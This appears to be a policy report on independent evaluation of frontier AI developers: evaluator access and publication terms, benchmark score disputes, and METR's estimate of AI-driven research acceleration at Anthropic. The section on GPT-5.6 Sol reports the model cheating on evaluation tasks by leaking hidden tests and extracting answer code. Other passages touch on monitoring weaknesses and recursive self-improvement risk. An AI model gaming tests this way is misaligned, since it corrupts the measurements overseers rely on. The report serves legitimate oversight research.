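| Arrangement | Payment | Access | Time | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 contracts | Offered to all, some decline | Unreleased models, some with fewer safeguards | Before release | Confidential information | Written approval needed |
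| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Unreleased model | Before release | Anthropic could edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | None | Internal models, reasoning text, non-public facts | One month | Any non-public facts | No approval needed |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | None for METR | Code, documents, some staff | Three weeks | Sensitive information, with no independent disclosure | Broad summary only |
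| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Unspecified | Narrow investigation | One review at a time | Covered by approval | Approval needed |
| Anthropic's middle tier | Unspecified | More information | Unspecified | Open to public challenge | No approval needed |
| Anthropic's top tier (METR) | None | Close to an employee's | Ongoing, as Amodei pledged | Narrow categories, open to public challenge | No approval needed |
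| Faculty at Anthropic | Paid by Anthropic | Unsettled when announced | Unspecified | Unsettled when announced | Unsettled when announced |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unspecified | Agreed models, code, training data, approved staff | Four months | Supporting evidence | Own conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None, but OpenAI covers computing | A few models, selected tests and documents | Six weeks | Non-public information | Nothing on internal-only models |

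Evaluators don't always have to give up publication rights to get deeper access, since METR has the deepest access at Anthropic and can publish without approval. Companies sometimes present the two as a trade, however, and the monitoring exercise at OpenAI fits that description. Payment alone doesn't explain the differences in publication rights either, because METR was unpaid in every row but had different rights each time.

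The new arrangements do provide much more time. Six people working full-time for four months would provide about 100 person-weeks, compared with six for the monitoring exercise. Even if Apollo lost half its time to OpenAI's restrictions, it would still have about eight times as much as METR and Redwood had together.

### What critics say the pilots lack

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but argued that it doesn't meet that commitment. OpenAI instead linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

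Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI agreed different terms with each assessor and acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR will look at alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire's role is less like a public audit. It will help debug models during training, and ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine has an interest in the matter.

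The limits on talking to staff probably reduce the depth of scrutiny the most. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the programme is much more restrictive than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

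Von Arx argues that employees show evaluators what they are missing. An outsider can spend weeks on the wrong system when an engineer could have identified the weak point in a minute. But an engineer who knows that management will hear about the conversation may keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that they have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

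Both Apollo and Transluce won the right to explain the limits they worked under. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This helps readers judge how much to discount the results, though it doesn't make the evaluation deeper. If other evaluators reported the same details, researchers could compare refusals across companies, which they can't do while the terms stay secret.

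### Why developers want limits, and the case for embedding

Developers have some legitimate reasons for restricting evaluators. A report on how a company trains and monitors its models might reveal methods that cost a great deal to develop. Evaluators work for several competing companies, and some may later join one of them. Embedded staff are also much more likely than remote testers to come across secrets by accident.

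Other information is dangerous rather than commercially valuable. A detailed account of how to get round a monitoring system would help attackers until the developer fixed the weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such delays. A delay with a fixed end is very different from a veto, although it still lets a developer announce a fault and its solution together.

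Trade secrets and safety evidence overlap. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that companies may treat the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk as crucial intellectual property. Details of how a company trained a model, for example, could both help a competitor and explain why the model deceives its users. A rule that protects all intellectual property would therefore let the developer withhold much of the safety evidence.

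Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that embedding evaluators can ease this conflict. Evaluators who work on company premises can look at sensitive systems without taking copies away. They can see the monitoring, permissions and working practices around a model, which matter a great deal when the risk comes from the developer's own use of AI. They can also follow up odd results more easily because the people and records that might explain them are close by. An evaluator who already knows the systems can start work quickly after an incident.

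The main evidence so far comes from small pilots. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots were short and narrow. The pilots also had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from being on site rather than having the same access remotely.

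The terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend are stricter than most of the existing ones:

- Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and the developer should give a specific reason for each refusal.
- Assessments should run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months.
- The developer should have only a narrow right to redact, and evaluators should say whether redactions affect their conclusions.
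- Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, and particularly serious ones eventually to government.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest. Even there, customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits.

Embedding evaluators in a company can compromise their independence, however much access they get. In Tirole's analysis, supervisors form hidden bargains more easily with people they deal with repeatedly, and six people who share an office with Anthropic's staff for years will make friends there. UA.News reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the most important difference, which is that a regulator sends the bank inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and promised access voluntarily.

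### Changing who pays and who chooses

Pooled funding, such as the common fund that Tech Policy Press proposes, would remove evaluators' need to charge developers a fee. METR has instead raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*, but few evaluators could do the same. A pool would also have to cover computing, which Transluce accepts from OpenAI. But the pressure METR describes in its footnote concerns relationships, and METR was already working without a fee, so a pool alone would have done little to relieve it.

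Cooling-off periods can protect a developer's secrets by stopping evaluators from moving to a rival, or protect evaluators' independence by stopping them from taking a job with the company they have just assessed. Charnock and colleagues suggest them to protect intellectual property, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* pair them with disclosures of conflicts of interest.

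Restrictions on moving between developers can even reduce independence. An evaluator barred from working at two companies at once would depend more on the one that gave it access, and couldn't compare the two. Under such a rule, METR's report on four companies would have needed separate teams. Few researchers are qualified to be evaluators, and long cooling-off periods could also discourage them from taking up the work.

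Developers would no longer choose their own evaluators if a public body assigned them at random from a list of qualified ones, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors. The evaluators would also need a legal right of access, because a developer could otherwise refuse to admit one it disliked. Security vetting could weaken assignment too, since a company that approves each individual, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff, can reject people it finds difficult. An outside body could do the vetting instead.

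### What the new laws require

Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to compulsory scrutiny. Kalkar and colleagues report that from 2028 large frontier developers must undergo annual independent audits by qualified professionals. Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, which means the developer hires the auditor. The quoted duty covers compliance with the law's own requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. An auditor could therefore confirm compliance without searching the developer's models for faults that the framework overlooked.

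California's SB 813 lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organisations by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. But the law doesn't require any developer to use one. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has launched a pilot in which the state selects up to five such organisations to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards, so developers at least don't choose the pool.

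The Gujarat experiment suggests that combining these approaches may not prevent false reports. Before the reform, audits there were compulsory and auditors could lose their right to practise, yet false reports were common. The result could be similar in Illinois if developers hired state-designated auditors under the new laws without independent assignment, pooled pay or routine checks.

The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Licensing would let the government exclude firms with obvious conflicts of interest. Whether it changed evaluators' incentives would depend on who chose a firm from the licensed list, and on whether a firm that published unfavourable findings could expect to be chosen again.

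## When developers and outsiders score the same model

Benchmark scores can sometimes show whether a different evaluator would have reached the same result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, so a developer, its rival and an outsider can all run the same one on the same model. Their scores often differ by a few points and occasionally by dozens. Most of the reasons have nothing to do with honesty, but an evaluator with a stake in the result can exploit nearly all of them.

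### Why one model gets several scores

A harness is the software around a model that gives it the task, carries out its commands and controls what it can remember. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on tasks they perform through a computer's command line. Epoch AI explains that people report Terminal-Bench scores for a model and harness together because the harness can greatly affect the score.

On Terminal-Bench's own 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 therefore led slightly when each model used its developer's harness, and Claude Fable 5 led slightly when both used Terminus 2, but both leads were within the margin of error.

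More computing power usually raises a score too. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) includes OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 88.8% alone and 91.9% in a mode where it hands work to subagents.

Benchmark tasks can change between versions. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Fable 5 scored 33.8%. Version 4.0 removed eight of the 74 tasks, revised 20 and adjusted the time and computing allowed. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Sol rose to 37.3% and Fable 5 to 44.5%, turning a near tie into a seven-point lead for Fable 5. Different effort settings could explain some of this change. Revisions don't always matter this much. When METR changed its own task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

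If an evaluator counts only the best attempt, more attempts raise the expected score. A model that solves a task 30% of the time scores 30% on average, but has an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries. Evaluators must also decide what counts as success. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, lists a version 4.1 in its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with the same 66 tasks but updated verifiers, the programs that mark the answers.

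A developer scoring its own model can choose the harness, the computing power, the number of attempts and which benchmark version to report. An outside tester takes most of these choices away, but the developer still decides which settings to offer and can advise the tester on how to use them.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs it and originally tested every model with the same deliberately basic harness.

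OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this harness severely limited its models' performance. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI said these settings matched how its products work, and recommended that people comparing models rely on tests with the same settings.

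When OpenAI launched Astra in September, ARC Prize tested the model on unpublished games using two harnesses, the standard one and one with OpenAI's context management. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% on the first and 99.9% on the second. Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none", so context management mattered far more than how long the model thought before each move.

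OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling, scoring 99.9%. ARC Prize called both scores state of the art, but treated the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies. It said a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness, but that it wasn't claiming Astra was one.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Both scores are correct, but only Sol's came from the standard harness. The comparison shows a gain of 92 points. On the standard harness alone the gain was 55 points, so the change of harness contributed the other 37.

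OpenAI's complaint was a good one for anyone worried about what a model can do, because the neutral test had missed much of an ability that paying customers could already use. OpenAI understood the model better than the independent evaluator did, and its stake in the result gave it a reason to investigate a low score. But OpenAI's harness also carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, unlike the notes a model keeps in the standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, so readers can use the developer's expertise without trusting the developer's own measurement.

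### Rivals' scores on Terminal-Bench

Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* says that Anthropic reported a Terminal-Bench 4.0 score of 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for Astra, a rival's model. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* reports that Artificial Analysis had the two models tied at 59.6%. Most of the 8.5-point gap in Anthropic's results comes from its higher score for Opus 5.5, since its score for Astra was only 1.7 points below Artificial Analysis's.

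The gap of 1.7 points for Astra is about one task out of 66. Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives Astra 58.2%, with a margin of 2.8 points for variation between runs. If two evaluators each had that margin, the margin on the difference between their scores would be about four points, so variation between runs could easily produce a gap of 1.7. The leaderboard's percentages are also consistent with five attempts at each task, or 330 in total. If so, Anthropic's figure for Astra is one success below the leaderboard's.

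The gap for Anthropic's own model is much larger, at 6.8 points, and probably exceeds the noise. The harness could explain most of it. Artificial Analysis used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that isn't built for any particular model, according to a company announcement archived by The Code. When run in Claude Code, Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on the leaderboard, close to Anthropic's figure.

The older version of the benchmark allows a wider comparison. In the table, the leaderboard scores come from runs in each developer's own harness:

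| Model and version | Its developer's figure | A rival's figure | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 2.1 | 88.0% | not shown | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2.1 | 82.7% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, 2.1 | 84.3% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 4.0 | 66.4% | not shown | 64.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4.0 | not shown | 57.9% | 58.2% |

All four developers' scores for their own models are higher than the leaderboard's, by 2.8 points on average. Their three scores for rivals' models are within 0.3 points of the leaderboard's. So few scores are weak evidence, but they suggest that developers get better results from their own models and don't understate their rivals'.

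OpenAI's higher score could come from skill as easily as from selection. OpenAI knows how to run GPT-5.5 better than anyone else, and it could have used a later version of Codex than the leaderboard did. Switching to OpenAI's harness accounts for 5.2 of the 9.8 points between OpenAI's figure and the Terminus 2 score. The remaining 4.6 could reflect settings, computing power or a favourable run.

Using a neutral harness doesn't make the comparison conclusive either. Anthropic got its higher figures on version 2.1 with mini-SWE-agent, the same harness Artificial Analysis used on version 4.0, where Opus 5.5 got its lower score. A harness can treat every company's model identically and still suit some better than others. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* used Terminus 2 throughout and put Opus 5.5 ahead of Astra by 0.4 points, a third of one task. A company choosing among these results could honestly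 report anything from a tie to a clear lead.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR (2026) measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR got three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its usual harness. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

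| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The usual rule of counting cheats as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It added that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so whoever writes the prompts can also influence the score.

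It isn't obvious which result OpenAI would have preferred. A horizon of 270 hours would impress customers, but could suggest that the model had crossed a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. A developer may therefore want a high score on one test and a low score on another, or have reasons to want either on the same test.

METR's independence was limited here. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, although METR says they checked only for confidential information and that the review didn't change the post's conclusions or tone. METR also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR's own measurement failed, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models.

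### Two disputes that changed practice

Evaluators had already learned from earlier disputes to state their test conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch tested the released model in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Epoch said OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and noted that it had tested 290 problems while OpenAI's result probably came from an earlier set of 180. The released o3 also differed from the model OpenAI had shown in December.

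The different problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180 and the model failed every added problem, it would still have scored about 16%.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced the o3 result, because its contract had barred it from doing so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Training on it would probably have raised both scores, since both models came from OpenAI, so the gap between the scores isn't evidence that the company did so, and a perfect match wouldn't have shown that it didn't. Problems that the developer has never seen provide a much better check, and Epoch set some aside for this.

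The second dispute concerned Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that a few companies could privately test many variants and publish only the best, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model and got scores 17 points apart. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which a company could use to train models that voters would like.

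Meta's best variant of Llama 4, a version tuned for conversation, ranked second on the Arena, while the version people could download ranked around 32nd when the Arena added it. The Arena's operators tightened their rules on how developers label models, but disputed parts of Singh and colleagues' analysis and defended testing before release. They have since formed a company that sells evaluations to developers, which gives them a new reason to keep those developers happy. Some of the researchers who criticized the Arena worked at Cohere, which builds competing models, so they had an interest too.

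### Developers as critics of benchmarks

Interested parties can also be the most thorough critics of a test. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that it had helped select in 2024. Companies had for years quoted scores on the set to a tenth of a point. OpenAI's staff examined the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about one in six of the whole set.

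OpenAI had the computing power and staff to check the problems one by one, and a commercial reason to care about points its models were losing unfairly. That motive also influenced its focus on problems that models failed. Studying those problems is a way to find tests that are too strict, but not tests that are too lenient, because the lenient ones are among the problems that models pass. OpenAI's investigation of ARC-AGI-3 also began with a score that seemed too low.

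Honest, accurate corrections can still bias a result if the developer corrects only the scores that are too low. Suppose ten benchmarks each misstate a model's ability by five points, five too high and five too low, so the average error is zero. If the developer finds and fixes only the five that are too low, the average becomes 2.5 points too high.

Besides errors that lowered OpenAI's scores, the SWE-bench audit found that leading models, including OpenAI's own, had been trained on some of the problems, which makes scores too high. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

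### Evaluators that sell training data

SWE-bench Pro came from Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* points out that OpenAI and Cohere were Scale's customers while Scale was scoring their models on its private leaderboard. Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they favor a client. In 2025 Meta, whose models Scale also ranks, bought 49% of the company.

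Such a firm could favour its clients without meaning to. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* simulates this with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standing in for the staff of two data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models on 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred it only 39% of the time. Neither judge had a client to please, but both favoured answers that resembled their own, a tendency other researchers have also found in language models. Human annotators have more varied tastes, so the effect could be smaller in a real company.

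These firms also influence rankings they don't run. Artificial Analysis (2026) includes GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, in its results. Surge AI, which sells training data, created the test. Artificial Analysis also lists benchmarks by Handshake AI, another data seller, and by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It runs these tests independently, but companies with an interest in the results wrote the questions.

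Snorkel AI, another data company, supports Terminal-Bench through a grants programme, and one of its staff is a senior reviewer for the benchmark. It also publishes five benchmarks of its own. No Claude model appears in the top three on any of them, although Opus 5.5 leads Terminal-Bench 4.0. The tasks are very different, and Snorkel may not have run every model on every test, so the difference in rankings is not evidence of favouritism. But readers can't rule it out without knowing who buys Snorkel's data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* proposes that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to developers, and that firms separate their evaluation staff from their sales staff, as banks do.

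### What a gap can reveal about incentives

A large gap between the developer's score and the outsider's shows that the test conditions differed, and full disclosure of those conditions can often show which one mattered. To identify the effect of incentives, researchers would need two rival companies to each test both companies' models with the same harnesses, computing power and number of attempts, then check whether each company still gave its own model a higher score than its rival gave that model. Differences in skill would remain, because engineers know their own company's model best, but an outsider could reduce them by giving both companies written instructions for each model.

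A company's motives are easier to see in how it reports its results. It might test many variants of a model and publish the results for only one, or compare its score with a rival's from a different evaluation harness. Outsiders can see these choices once all the results are published.

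## When developers and outsiders judge the same risk

Evaluators who run the same benchmark get comparable numbers. To judge a risk, they also have to decide which evidence matters, how much weight to give it and how much danger is too much, so their interests have more room to affect the conclusion. Outsiders rarely have evidence close to the developer's own when they judge a risk. They came closest in late 2026, when METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a question Anthropic had already been trying to answer itself.

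### What Anthropic and METR said, and when

AI developers use their current models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up the work enough, each new model arrives sooner and speeds up the work again, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. New abilities could then appear faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for this risk. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that it concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Crossing the threshold therefore brings extra work and cost.

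Anthropic's public position changed quickly. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimates from two of the company's system cards. Anthropic also had to describe the risk to investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) covers the first of two relevant filings.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Statement | Reported by |
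|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" | Rodriguez |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
| 22 September | METR's pre-release summary on Opus 5.5 | Covered the model's ability to speed up AI research | Tom's Guide |
| Before 5 November | Haiku 5.5 system card | Speed-up of about 1.7 times | Mowshowitz |
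| 2 November | Anthropic's share filing | Might soon reach the threshold | IT之家 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Speed-up of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Mowshowitz |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Zinner |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | Threshold met | Zinner |

In September, Anthropic also published a different kind of measure, which rated how much of its AI research and development fell at each level of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August, Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human oversight, for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. This measure couldn't show whether the pace had doubled, because a company can automate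 a quarter of its work without moving much faster if the remaining work is the bottleneck.

### How METR made its estimate

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, figures for computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics but excluded some particularly sensitive ones, and Anthropic occasionally refused to provide information.

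METR's team met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who, METR believes, knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. The researchers also collected data and did some of the analysis, so METR relied partly on the work of people whose employer it was assessing. Without their help, the assessment would probably have been shallower, because outsiders would have struggled to interpret so many internal records in eleven weeks.

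The main published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the speed-up would be 1.9.

The data included three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

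METR's overall judgement was less precise than the index. It thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the index's 95% interval because the interval covers only statistical uncertainty, not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Members of the team also disagreed with each other. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

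A speed-up can have causes other than AI, but METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure it considered very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that none of these accounts for why it lasted. The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which is consistent with AI being a cause.

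In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's workplace chat system, employees said on average that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

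### Objections to the estimate

METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a figure of around two. These checks make it unlikely that a single benchmark or model produced the result, but they wouldn't reveal a mistake shared by all the versions.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested one possible mistake of this kind. Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A line fitted through a jump looks steeper even if the underlying trend has hardly changed. In the example above, the 19 points could be 14 points of steady progress plus a single jump of 5. The lasting speed-up would then be 1.4, which is how Ord reads the scores.

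This matters a lot for the future because a one-off jump doesn't repeat every year. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR didn't base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR did say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers can evaluate Ord's argument themselves, but they have to take METR's reply largely on trust.

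METR listed other reasons for caution. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look fast. The speed-up also appears smaller when METR compares Anthropic with other companies rather than with its own past, possibly because Anthropic was catching up. However, the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical impact grew, and further automation could raise the pace again.

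The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result using public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. His check is useful because he didn't depend on Anthropic or METR for data, although public data can't show whether AI caused the acceleration.

### What the redactions leave readers unable to check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. According to a German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, it could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

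The redactions affected METR's findings unequally:

| Finding | What readers can examine |
|---|---|
| Benchmark progress sped up by about 1.9 times | The general method, the trend and partial checks with public data |
| Growth in computing power wasn't the cause | Mostly METR's statement |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Some staff comments and the timing, but little of the reasoning |
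| No major bottleneck is visible in the next 12 months | METR's conclusion, without its analysis of the bottlenecks |

The findings that matter most for judging the danger are also the hardest to check. A past speed-up worries people mainly because AI may have caused it and it may continue. METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert could therefore read the same material and reach a different conclusion. METR acknowledged the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

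Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

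The safety and commercial parts of this argument are both reasonable, but an outsider can't tell which one justified a particular deletion. The argument also applies only to publication, since a second evaluator or a government body could check the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand it.

### Why METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's

The most obvious explanation for the gap between Anthropic's estimate of 1.7 and METR's 1.9 is that METR had data from newer models, which is also the explanation METR gave, according to Infobae. Anthropic's estimate falls within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the two don't conflict statistically. The gap can be explained without assuming bias on either side.

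Timing explains part of the larger gap between METR's result and the August risk report. Anthropic had finished training Model 2 by August but didn't finish Model 4 until September or October. If the company was accelerating, an honest estimate made in August should have been lower than one made in October.

The August wording deserves more scrutiny than the number. Rodriguez says METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. If those figures resemble what Anthropic had in August, the phrase "by less than a factor of 2" was correct but left out how close the company was to its threshold, and a reader could just as easily have assumed 1.2. Here the outsider contributed by publishing an estimate with a range.

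Definitions could matter more than any of this. METR's estimate of 1.9 covers speed-up from all causes, while the threshold concerns only acceleration from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase above the old pace, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or to 1.4 and 2.4 times at the ends of METR's interval. Two careful evaluators could look at this evidence and disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

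The threshold also covers expected progress, since the policy described in Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* calls for extra measures when specialists either observe or anticipate a doubling of the reference pace. Someone who looked at next year's plans could therefore conclude that the threshold had been met even if someone who looked only at released models did not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but said her colleagues did the investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

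It isn't clear whether a low or a high estimate would have suited Anthropic better, so either could look self-serving. Crossing the threshold meant new obligations and bad publicity about safety. But the company was also selling shares, and investors might be impressed by a developer whose AI was helping it move twice as fast. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the sale at up to $64.4 billion, at a price that could value the company at about $1.02 trillion. IT之家 notes that sceptics may dismiss such claims in a share filing as promotion. Omitting a known risk from a filing can also lead to lawsuits.

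### One evaluator with two levels of access

METR assessed AI's effect on Anthropic's research under two sets of terms that autumn, so we can compare the terms without having to account for differences in skill or scepticism between evaluators.

| | September summary | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten business days | About eleven weeks |
| Access | Opus 5.5 through an interface | Internal models' scores, training records, documents and staff |
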